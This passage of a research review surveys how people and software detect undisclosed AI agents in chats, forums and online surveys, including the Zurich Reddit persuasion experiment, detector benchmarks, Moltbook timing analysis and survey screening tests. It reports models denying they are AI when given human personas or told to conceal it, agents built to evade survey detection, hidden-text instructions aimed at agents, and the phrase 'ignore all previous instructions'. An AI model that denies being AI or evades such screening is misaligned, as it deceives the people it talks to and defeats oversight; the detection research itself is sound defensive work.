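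Russell and colleagues found their first expert among five readers with varied backgrounds, then recruited four more with similar experience. All four did well, which suggests the first was not a fluke, though five people are a small sample. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (2025) offers some support, citing a study in which journal editors had trouble recognising AI-written papers but did better if they had used language models before.

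### Why the results differ

Practice seems to matter most. Untrained readers do badly even when they can read whole articles. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts written by people and by six families of language models, and participants could not tell the two kinds apart. Longer texts are therefore not enough if readers don't know what to look for.

The type of practice may matter too. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who often used chatbots or knew more about language models. Russell and colleagues' experts also edited and reworked chatbot text, which may have taught them to recognize its patterns. None of these studies tested such experts on live chat, so it is unclear how much of their skill would apply there.

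Readers would have less text to work with in a group conversation than in an article. In Yan and colleagues' groups, each member wrote about ten messages on average, so an agent limited to 20 words per message would produce 200 words at most, which leaves little room for a formulaic structure or a vague conclusion. Participants also had to read messages as they arrived while working on the task, whereas Russell and colleagues' pay rates imply that readers spent four to eight minutes on each article.

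Suspicion helps less. It gives people a reason to ask probing questions, and the judges in Jones and Bergen's study were most accurate when they wrote something strange or tried to override the model's instructions. But someone who becomes more willing to answer "AI" without asking such questions will mislabel more humans as well as identify more agents.

All these experiments used text. Yan and colleagues note that voice, video, a lasting identity or repeated contact might change the result. Someone who has worked with a person for years has far more to compare a message with than a stranger who met "Kevin" ten minutes ago.

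One person's hunch about whether a chat partner is an AI is nearly worthless as evidence. A panel of practised readers is a better option when an account has written long posts. At Russell and colleagues' rate of two dollars per reader, five opinions on a text cost ten dollars. That is affordable for a disputed case but not for every post on a busy forum.

### The r/changemyview experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds by posting undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview. On this section of the discussion site Reddit, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

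404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the experiment used more than a thousand AI-written comments. Some were written as invented people with a personal stake in the topic, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor, and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement.

Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This comes from a draft of the results, which compared how often each kind of comment won the award that users give to comments that change their minds. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the arguments and how much from the invented life stories. The researchers later decided not to publish the results.

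The draft also stated that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This fits the experiments but is weaker evidence, because nobody asked the users, and some may have had doubts they didn't voice. A person had also checked the comments, which wouldn't happen with an agent posting on its own.

Reddit's software detected more than its users did. According to Administrata's repost of the 404 Media article, the researchers created 34 accounts and Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of them, hiding their posts without telling the account holder. That would leave 13, the number given in heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The filters may have reacted to signs of spam, such as new accounts that behaved alike, rather than to signs that a language model had written the posts.

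The experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it, as a planned step in the study. The moderators told the forum in April 2025. In their post, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, they said that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company hadn't known either. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands.

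The main ethical objection was that people who had come to talk to other people became research subjects without their consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and disagreed that such deception carried little risk. The researchers replied that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

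The moderators disputed that the study was necessary, arguing that OpenAI had already studied persuasion with data from the forum without experimenting on people without their consent (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025). The university said it would investigate and review how it assesses such projects.

Researchers can use old threads to learn which arguments persuade people, but not whether anybody would notice an AI account in a live discussion. Yan and colleagues studied that question with volunteers. Like the Zurich researchers, they hid the agents, but their participants had agreed to take part in a study and were told about the agents at the end. Paid volunteers in a ten-minute task may be less alert than regular forum members, but Yan and colleagues could ask every participant about every teammate, which the Zurich researchers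 could not do without revealing their experiment.

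## Can software tell from text and timing?

Software now recognises AI writing in long English texts almost without error, but it does much worse on chat messages. Regular timing can show that a program is posting from an account, but irregular timing doesn't rule this out. A screener can collect such passive evidence without contacting the other party. It comes from the wording of messages, how each reply depends on the message before it, and when an account acts.

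### Social bots

In the 2010s, researchers built software to find social bots, automated accounts that pose as people on sites such as Twitter. According to Li, a decade of this work showed that these accounts differ from people's in timing, language and connections to other accounts. Many of the bots followed scripts, so a detector could look for repeated text, fixed schedules and the following of large numbers of accounts.

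A language model can write a new message every time, which makes repeated text a less dependable clue. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) say that bots built on language models are harder to detect than earlier ones, but think their connections may still reveal them. On Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all AI agents, they found unusually many accounts with about 10 to 25 connections. Earlier studies had found abnormal spikes in connection counts on networks used by people and attributed them to bots. This method can't be used in a group chat, an inbox or a marketplace, where there is no network of followers to examine.

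### Long texts

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. DetectGPT, for example, makes small changes to a passage that keep its meaning, then compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the original and the changed versions. If the changes lower the probability sharply, that suggests a model wrote the original, because models tend to produce wording to which they assign high probability. Other detectors, such as Pangram, learn to distinguish human from AI text using labelled examples. A screener can also ask a general-purpose language model who wrote a text.

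Asking a language model whether a person or an AI wrote a text used to work badly. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 models the same 860 documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55% at identifying who wrote the prose, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from 2026, scored 94%. The researchers then ran a smaller set of models on 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, averaging 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the study's twelve authors works for Pangram's maker, but the study rates Pangram's competitors just as highly.

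These rates are good enough for routine use. If a site had 100,000 posts of this length and AI wrote 1,000 of them, the software would catch about 970 of those and wrongly flag about 10 of the 99,000 written by people. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

Detection rates vary widely between detectors. *MELD* (2026), which introduces a detector of the same name, compares several products at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of human texts. Even with attempts to disguise the AI texts, Grammarly and QuillBot caught 98% and GPTZero 93%. Three older open-source detectors, RADAR, GLTR and LLMDet, caught 43%, 36% and 15%. RADAR missed more than half the AI texts at this threshold despite a respectable AUC of 0.82.

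General-purpose models can also often tell which company's model wrote a text. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model exceeded 35% for texts from the other eight labs. Such a result could show an investigator which AI provider might hold the logs. But models can also recognize individual writers, so a forum that sends members' posts to one could expose people who write under pseudonyms. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

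### Chat messages

A chat message is short and casual, and it often makes little sense without the message before it. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) presents a detector for live chats and notes that most detection research has dealt with passages of text rather than dialogue.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests. Each of the 557 items pairs a chat with a person and a chat with an AI, and the software has to pick the person. GPTZero was right in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the human judges.

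But a moderator usually has to judge one suspicious account, without knowing that exactly one of two parties is an AI. When GPTZero labelled each party separately, its accuracy fell to 77%. Suppose it is equally likely to mislabel a person and an agent, and a forum uses it to screen 1,000 accounts, of which agents run 100. It would flag about 77 agents and just over 200 people, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

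Hager and colleagues tried several language models as judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did best, at 78% and 76%, while some older or smaller models did no better than chance. Even the best two lost most of their advantage when the AI party had the introverted persona from the original experiment.

| Judge | Correct, AI without persona | Correct, AI with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
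| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| People | 68.5% | 39.9% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed with the persona. It did poorly on the scripted program ELIZA, where it was right in only 59% of pairs, while both language models were right every time. GPTZero checks for statistical patterns typical of popular language models, and ELIZA's stock replies don't have them. Such a detector can therefore miss a crude bot that a human moderator would recognise immediately.

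Longer chats were not consistently easier to classify. The AI parties were older models, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and their questioners were trying to expose them. An ordinary conversation with a current agent might contain fewer clues. On the other hand, the newer judges in Desai and colleagues' study may do better on chats than Opus 4.6 did, but they were tested on much longer texts. The classifier in Yan and colleagues' group chats was far more accurate than GPTZero, but it was trained and tested on the same agents.

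*Semantic Delta* (Scantamburlo, 2026) proposes a measure that needs less computation. A program scores how strongly a dialogue relates to each of many themes, then subtracts the second-highest score from the highest. This difference was larger for AI dialogues than for human texts, which Scantamburlo interprets as a more rigid focus on one theme. But the human texts included film-style scripted dialogue, literature and online discussions, so genre may explain part of the result. Scantamburlo suggests using the measure alongside other detectors.

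### New models, edited text and second languages

Detectors learn from existing models, so they could be less accurate on text from a new one. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also used 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the test. Of the articles that Pangram classified as human, the language models labelled between 0.5% and 5% as AI-written. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so some of the disagreements may be Pangram's mistakes.

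Text that a person has edited with AI is harder to classify, partly because people disagree about whether it counts as AI-written. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, the leading models labeled it AI-written in 77% to 81% of cases. Desai and colleagues count every such text as AI prose, even in a set where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers didn't score it on these texts. A forum needs to decide which AI edits count as AI writing before it chooses a detector. If members may use AI to correct their grammar, a detector that catches every light edit will mostly flag people who have followed the rules.

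No detector can tell from the words alone whether an agent sent them or a person pasted them in from a chatbot.

Much less is known about people who write in a second language. They may use more common words and simpler sentences, which a detector based on predictability could misclassify as AI writing. They also have more reason to use translation software. Desai and colleagues measured false alarms only on English texts, excluding all others because they suspected machine translation. Their nearly perfect result applies to second-language writers only if the English texts included many of them. A forum with an international membership should test a detector on its members' older posts, written before chatbots were common, and calculate the false alarm rate for second-language writers separately.

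An agent's writing may also become easier to recognise over time. Hashemi and Macy ran Sapling's commercial AI detector on 100 random Chirper.ai posts per day from April 2023 to May 2024. The average probability of AI authorship rose over this period. They suggest that the agents reinforced one another's style. This fits their other findings that connected agents' posts grew more alike and that agents drifted from the personalities in their original instructions.

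The paper doesn't test this explanation. Chirper.ai could, for example, have switched to models whose text was easier to detect. The paper also gives the total as 383,000 posts, about nine times what 100 a day would produce. Even if the explanation is right, an agent on a forum for people reads mostly human writing, which might have a different effect.

### ChatbotID and the dependence of replies

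People in a conversation influence each other. If one becomes irritable, the other may too, and the first may then react to that. In *ChatbotID*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Yi, Wang and colleagues tried to detect chatbots by measuring this influence in both directions.

They used the Granger causality test, which economists developed to find out whether one series of numbers helps to predict another. To apply it to a chat, a program first gives each message a score, such as how positive it is. This produces one series for each party. To test whether Ann influences Ben, the program then makes two sets of predictions:

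1. It predicts each of Ben's scores from his own earlier scores.
2. It predicts them again from his earlier scores and Ann's.
3. It compares the errors. If Ann's scores reduce the error by more than chance would explain, Ann "Granger-causes" Ben.

The comparison uses the formula

F = ((R − U) / p) / (U / (n − 2p − 1))

where R is the sum of squared errors without Ann's scores, U is the sum with them, p is the number of earlier messages from each party that the program uses, and n is the number of messages it predicts. Suppose each party wrote 20 messages and p is 1. The program can predict 19 of Ben's scores, because the first has no predecessor. If R is 10 and U is 7.5, F is 2.5 / (7.5 / 16), or about 5.3. A value this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.035, below the usual limit of 0.05.

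"Causality" is a generous name for this. Ann's scores might predict Ben's because both are reacting to the same bad news.

In 200 dialogues, Yi and colleagues found that each person's mood predicted the other's, with average p-values of 0.04 and 0.01. In dialogues with a chatbot, the person's mood predicted the chatbot's (0.03), but the chatbot's did not predict the person's (0.45).

The full system adds these results to a language model's analysis of the text. During training, the model learned to label the dialogue, to predict which Granger tests would be significant, and to spot four faults: unmet goals, factual errors, violations of common sense and faulty logic. Its accuracy on four collections of English dialogues was 82% to 87%, compared with 63% to 69% without the Granger results and the faults.

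Those figures depend heavily on how the researchers made the chatbot dialogues. They took finished conversations between two people, removed one person's messages and had a model such as GPT-4 write replacements. The other person's messages stayed the same. That person had never seen the chatbot's words and so could not have been influenced by them. With no influence, p-values average 0.5, close to the 0.45 that Yi and colleagues found. The asymmetry therefore probably comes from this method and may not exist in live conversations with chatbots.

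The replacements could also create some of the faults the system learned to recognise. If the original agent offered a table at seven and the chatbot offers one at eight, the customer's next message, "Seven is perfect," makes the conversation look illogical.

Even on this data, the advantage over detectors that use only the text was modest, ranging from 0.2 percentage points over the best of them on one collection to about 6 on another. Accuracy also depended on length.

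| Turns in the dialogue | Accuracy across three collections |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60–61% |
| 6–10 | 76–79% |
| 10–15 | 83–85% |
| More than 15 | 87–89% |

The formula explains part of this pattern. It works only when n − 2p − 1 is at least 1, so each party must have written at least five messages even when p is 1. When p is 5, the highest value the researchers used, the minimum is 17. Many exchanges with a marketplace seller are shorter than that. A convincing test of the idea would need recorded conversations in which people really were answering a chatbot, such as those Hager and colleagues used.

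### The Moltbook Illusion

An agent that wakes on a timer should act at more regular intervals than one that a person prompts whenever they like. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li used this idea to estimate which Moltbook accounts were acting on their own and which had a person prompting them.

Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Dividing by the average makes it possible to compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts daily. Here are two accounts with five posts each:

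| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in hours | 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 | 0.2, 12, 0.5, 20 |
| Average gap | 4.05 | 8.18 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 8.32 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.03 | 1.02 |

(A common variant of the standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of gaps, gives 1.18 for Account B.)

Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Only 9,838 of 55,932 authors had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1.0 and the rest were in between.

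Li concluded that people were behind most of the posts that made Moltbook famous, such as those about AI consciousness and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. For three of the six themes Li traced, the first account to post on the theme had a coefficient above 1.0. Another theme, hostility to humans, began with an account at 0.88, in the ambiguous range, but Li also attributed it to people because its share of posts fell sevenfold after a shutdown of the site.

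### Irregular agents and regular people

A score above 1.0 is weak evidence of a person. If an agent is equally likely to post at any moment, regardless of when it last posted, the gaps between its posts have a standard deviation equal to their average, so its coefficient is about 1 without any human involvement. An agent that responds to other accounts' posts could easily come close to this pattern.

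Even an agent with a perfect timer may look irregular, because it doesn't have to post each time it wakes. If it posts with probability q at each wake-up, independently of the others, its coefficient of variation is the square root of 1 − q. An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71, and it has to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to score below 0.5. *Autoreflection* lists other causes of irregular timing, including replies to mentions, repeated attempts after an error, a closed laptop and an owner who has run out of paid usage. It concludes that timing can settle whether an account is automated only when the timing is regular.

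Timing can be irregular even when an account is known to be automated or obviously is. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reports that its own Moltbook agents were scheduled to run every 20 minutes, but that stalled sessions had to be restarted by hand and the frequency was sometimes changed. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the most active accounts and classified 99 as irregular. These accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and about a quarter of all gaps were shorter than a second, which no person could manage. These scores are not directly comparable with Li's, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li left comments out on the grounds that agents often write them in reaction to something.

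The opposite mistake can happen when a person instructs an agent to promote a cryptocurrency every time it wakes, because the posts will be regular. Li acknowledges that someone could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts.

The heartbeat also changed during the study. Li describes a Moltbook check-in about every four hours, as do Weidener and colleagues, while *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* gives OpenClaw's default as 30 minutes. Archived copies of Moltbook's instructions largely resolve the conflict. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the site changed the interval from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, 2026, in the middle of Li's two-week sample. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for four days and then every 30 minutes for two would have an average gap of 1.2 hours and a standard deviation of 1.4 hours, for a coefficient of variation of 1.17. Li's method would classify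 this agent as under human influence even though it had only followed the schedule.

In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) looked for the four-hour rhythm in Moltbook's first week and found almost none. On a scale from 0 (activity spread evenly over the cycle) to 1 (all activity at the same point in the cycle), the site scored 0.03. But Eziz analysed the whole site at once. If thousands of agents each became active every four hours but started at different times, their rhythms would cancel out, so the low score is only weak evidence against Li's account-by-account approach.

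Li also compared timing with other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language and the account owners' X profiles. Neither was significantly related to timing. Li interprets this to mean that each captures a different aspect of human influence, but it is equally possible that timing, the other signs or all of them fail to measure it. Li didn't know for certain how any of the accounts were operated, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

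Another set of timing rules produced a very different result. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* looked for signs of a human daily routine, such as silences of more than 12 hours or few posts between midnight and 8 a.m. on the US East Coast, and flagged only 8.8% of its sample as possibly run by people. These rules can miss a person in Tokyo, where it is early afternoon when it is midnight in New York. They may also flag an OpenClaw agent whose owner has limited it to daytime hours.

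### The 44-hour shutdown

Li's main evidence for the method comes from Moltbook's shutdown, after which every agent needed a new login key. Li reasoned that people actively using their agents would get new keys first, while unattended agents would stay silent until their owners noticed the problem. As predicted, 87.7% of authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

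Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that 47.9% of active authors looked autonomous between February 3 and 6, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li's explanation is that agents with a heartbeat came back before the people did because they needed no manual reconfiguration. This contradicts the first account. The order of return can't confirm the theory if the theory can explain either group returning first.

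The shutdown dates are also inconsistent. Li has the site going offline at 17:35 UTC on January 31 and returning at 13:25 on February 3, almost 68 hours later. A return at the same time on February 2 would shorten the shutdown to about 44 hours, close to the gap of about 42 hours that Eziz measured in the archived record. Li's data include comments from February 2, when the site was supposedly offline. If the site did return that day, the "first six hours" began a full day after the restart, and the authors in that group weren't the first to come back.

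The shutdown also distorts the scores it is supposed to validate. An agent that posted every four hours, 11 times before the shutdown and 11 times after it, would have 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.44. Li's method, as described, removes only gaps of less than a second, so it would classify this agent as human-influenced. Accounts that were active before the shutdown and returned promptly would tend to look irregular for this reason alone.

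The 15.3% and 54.8% figures are therefore reasonable measures of how regularly accounts posted, but poor estimates of how many had a person behind them. A better test would use agents whose owners recorded every manual prompt.

### What timing can establish

Timing is much better at revealing automation and coordination. Li found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, almost all on February 5. These made up about a third of the comments collected in the first part of the study. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for repeated text could have missed the connection. Li concludes that a single operator was probably running all four accounts from a script.

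A moderator on a site meant for people could use the same methods to find accounts that post around the clock at fixed intervals, write long replies within a second, or repeatedly appear together. These patterns are strong evidence of a program, but the program may not be an AI agent. Many people and companies write their own posts and use scheduling software to publish them, which produces very regular timing.

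An operator can also add random delays to avoid notice. The agents in Yan and colleagues' experiment posted at about half of their checks. Even without such delays, they would score about 0.71 by the formula above, which is in the range that Li considers ambiguous.

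## What can be learned by testing or questioning the other party?

A screener can give the other party a task or question that people and agents should respond to differently. Agents can now do almost all the quick tasks that most people can, so the best tests in 2026 involve observing how the party types or planting text that only software reads. Asking directly whether the party is an AI is useful mainly when the answer is yes.

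### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website sets before it lets a visitor register, post or buy something. In 2003, Luis von Ahn and three colleagues described the idea as a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs. Early versions showed distorted letters. As programs learned to read them, websites began asking visitors to pick out images or drag pieces into place, and analysing how they move and click.

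*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%. All three read distorted text without error. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) had found the best agents 53 percentage points behind people, although on a different set of puzzles.

The agents did much worse when their solving process was checked as well as their answer. Song and colleagues ran this version for eight of the ten kinds of puzzle, checking, for example, whether clicks landed on their targets and whether a drag followed a plausible path. Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24% on these puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 45%. The way a visitor solves a puzzle may therefore be better evidence of whether the visitor is an agent than the solution is.

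Even if an agent passes only 45% of the time, the test is a weak barrier when the website allows retries. With that chance on each independent attempt, the agent would pass at least once in three attempts 83% of the time. The models tested are also no longer the newest. The main results compare them only with one another, so a website would still have to find out how many people fail the process checks. A CAPTCHA also applies only at the moment it is solved, so an owner can solve it in person and then hand the account to an agent.

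### Online surveys

Surveys are the best-studied case of active screening. Researchers pay strangers to answer questions online, so a participant can earn money by having an agent answer. Researchers also control the whole survey page, so they can put almost any test on it.

Most surveys already contain attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly agree" for one item, to catch people who don't read the questions. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks worked when the main concern was human error, but that language models reliably follow complex instructions.

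Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a survey-taking agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it a new demographic profile for each run. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Some surveys also ask whether respondents have visited the moon or been elected president, to catch careless or automated answers, and the agent never claimed to have done either.

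Westwood also tried "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but beyond most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly or writing a program in FORTRAN. The agent declined 97.7% of them. In another item, Westwood instructed humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

The agent was less convincing on general knowledge. Across all profiles, it matched 75% of US states with their capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically good for a typical respondent. The study shows that an agent can get through a survey's defences, but it provides little evidence of how many agents are taking surveys.

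The body image, weight and eating disorders (BIWED) laboratory tried to keep AI agents out of its research. *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive* (2026), by Catherine Walker, George Bizer and two students at Union College, warns that bot screening and expensive participant panels may no longer guarantee valid data, because OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can complete a survey much as a person would. Agents and people still produced different results on video tasks, online games, open-ended questions and reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service.

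The open-ended questions may not work for long. Westwood's agent matched its vocabulary and spelling mistakes to the education level in its profile, so a customised agent may lack the clues that expose an off-the-shelf ChatGPT agent. A survey designer also needs to know how often human respondents fail each test.

### Five tests that separated agents from people

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to be sure these participants were human. They also gave the survey to three commercial agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus), along with short instructions to avoid detection.

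Five tests wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the people and caught more than 40% of these agents:

- The typing test looked for unusually fast or even typing, too few keystrokes, and patterns of pasting that people don't normally produce.
- A reverse shibboleth in several parts asked for abilities that people seldom have.
- Two tests used transparent text, which a person can't see but an agent may read. One told the reader to choose an unlikely option, the other to write an unlikely answer.
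- reCAPTCHA v3 scored the visitor's behaviour without showing a puzzle.

The other seven were of little use. Some caught fewer than 5% of the agents, while others flagged more than 16% of the people. Attention checks, impossible claims, requests to admit AI use and tasks with sound or images were not among the useful tests, although the BIWED laboratory had found video tasks helpful. Without human participants, Zhang and colleagues might have judged a test effective when it was also hard for people.

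The typing test was the strongest. It caught every commercial agent that worked from the short instructions and flagged nobody who took the survey in person. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms.

| Source of responses | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
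| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 37.0% | 41.0% |

If the five tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, agents wrote about 40% of the MTurk responses and 4% of the Prolific ones. These estimates may be too high, because the 2.4% comes from people tested in person with a research assistant nearby, and someone at home might look up an answer and paste it in. The 2.4% is also only 5 people out of 211, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The researchers chose the tests partly for their low failure rates among these same people, so a new group might fail slightly more often. The tests flagged 6% of the Prolific responses, which was not significantly different from the in-person rate.

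The estimates could also be too low if the tests missed some agents. When a person helped Atlas through the survey, the tests caught it only 67% of the time, though the researchers think a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. The result still suggests that tests may miss mixed accounts, where a person can step in whenever a test requires one.

### How many survey-takers are agents?

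Other researchers have found far fewer agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an April 2026 study in which Prolific's own detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. In an earlier trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of the 124 completed by people.

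Prolific paid for the study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the tool to them. In both studies, however, MTurk was much worse than the other platforms.

Gordon also doubts that the flagged responses came from language models. The responses showed poor comprehension and consistency, while the chatbots his team tested did better than people on nearly every measure. He suspects the responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

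Some of the wider debate rests on weaker evidence. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, examined reaction times from 39 Prolific participants and found several that resembled simulated bot data more than human performance. They had no confirmed agents for comparison, so the pattern could have come from unusual people. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that this paper and Westwood's overstate the problem and conflate separate risks. Gordon also co-wrote that reply, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific.

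### What happens when the operator knows the tests

Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that could take the survey undetected. The tests detected all six agents built by experts who hadn't seen the survey. Another expert, who knew every test and could practise on the survey itself, built an agent that the tests never detected. However, that expert left reCAPTCHA out of the attempt to avoid breaking the terms of use for web browsers.

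The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so nobody would make money from surveys this way. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the study, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) are not reassured by this protection because agents are quickly getting cheaper. An operator who wants to sway an opinion poll or defraud a buyer may also be willing to pay six dollars.

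Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly so that operators can't prepare for them. Tchernichovski and Jacoby reply that science depends on publishing methods, and that operators can learn from every published set of tests which behaviour to suppress. They favour physical evidence such as eye movements, but warn that stricter verification means more surveillance and may drive away undocumented workers, political minorities and others with good reason to stay off a register.

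Few of these tests transfer to a conversation. Only the platform can record keystrokes, and an agent that sends messages through a linked device or a programming interface doesn't type into a page. An agent that reads the page's code will find hidden text, but one that works from screenshots may not. A screen reader may also read the text aloud, so a forum that banned everyone who followed a hidden instruction could ban blind members.

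### "Are you an AI?"

Someone in a private chat can test the other party only by asking questions, but people often do not ask directly whether it is an AI. For *RealityTest* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute showed 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about this. Another 18% were questions about the other party's life or background, 11% were requests for something a person could do, such as a video call, and 3% were tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions". The remaining 37% contained no explicit test. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match.

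The researchers then asked 17 text models the direct questions. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction about whether to reveal that it was an AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 revealed it in 92% of its answers, GPT-5.1 in 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 66% and GPT-4o in 13%. The lowest rate was 8%, and Google's models were all near the bottom. Models revealed it less often in roles that involved deceiving someone, such as a financial scam, than in customer service.

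The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in disclosure, and the choice of model for 18%, so asking again in different words may help. Twenty turns of conversation before the question raised disclosure in some scenarios and lowered it in others.

An operator can suppress most disclosure with one sentence. When the researchers added "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the models that had disclosed most often, disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Opus 4.6, which had disclosed nearly 90% of the time when given no role, fell to below 5%.

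The result was even clearer in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams that gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona and asked each model five questions, 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 answers, even when the question stated that deceiving people with AI was unethical and that the model should say it was an AI. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the newer ones in *RealityTest* were not much more likely to admit it when instructed to conceal what they were.

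Indirect questions have the same problem. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, how they had acquired their knowledge. With no persona or an ordinary assistant role, the models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of answers. When given the persona of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or business owner, they acknowledged it in only 36%, and some described made-up medical training.

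Diep then tried to restore disclosure in the neurosurgeon role. A general instruction to put honesty first raised the disclosure rate only from 23% to 26%, while the instruction "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 67%. Operators who want their agents to be truthful should therefore tell them specifically to answer honestly about what they are, but a screener can't control what an operator writes.

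The value of asking can be worked out from these rates. Suppose 10% of the accounts in a marketplace belong to agents and no person ever claims to be an AI. An admission then identifies an agent with certainty. The effect of any other answer depends on how often agents admit it:

| Share of agents that admit it | Chance that an account is an agent if it doesn't admit it |
|---|---|
| 92% | 0.9% |
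| 66% | 3.6% |
| 8% | 9.3% |
| 3% | 9.7% |

If the operator has told the agent to lie, its denial that it is an AI gives the screener almost no information. The question is easy to ask and worth asking, but a protocol shouldn't treat a denial as grounds for clearing anyone.

### Bot-Mod

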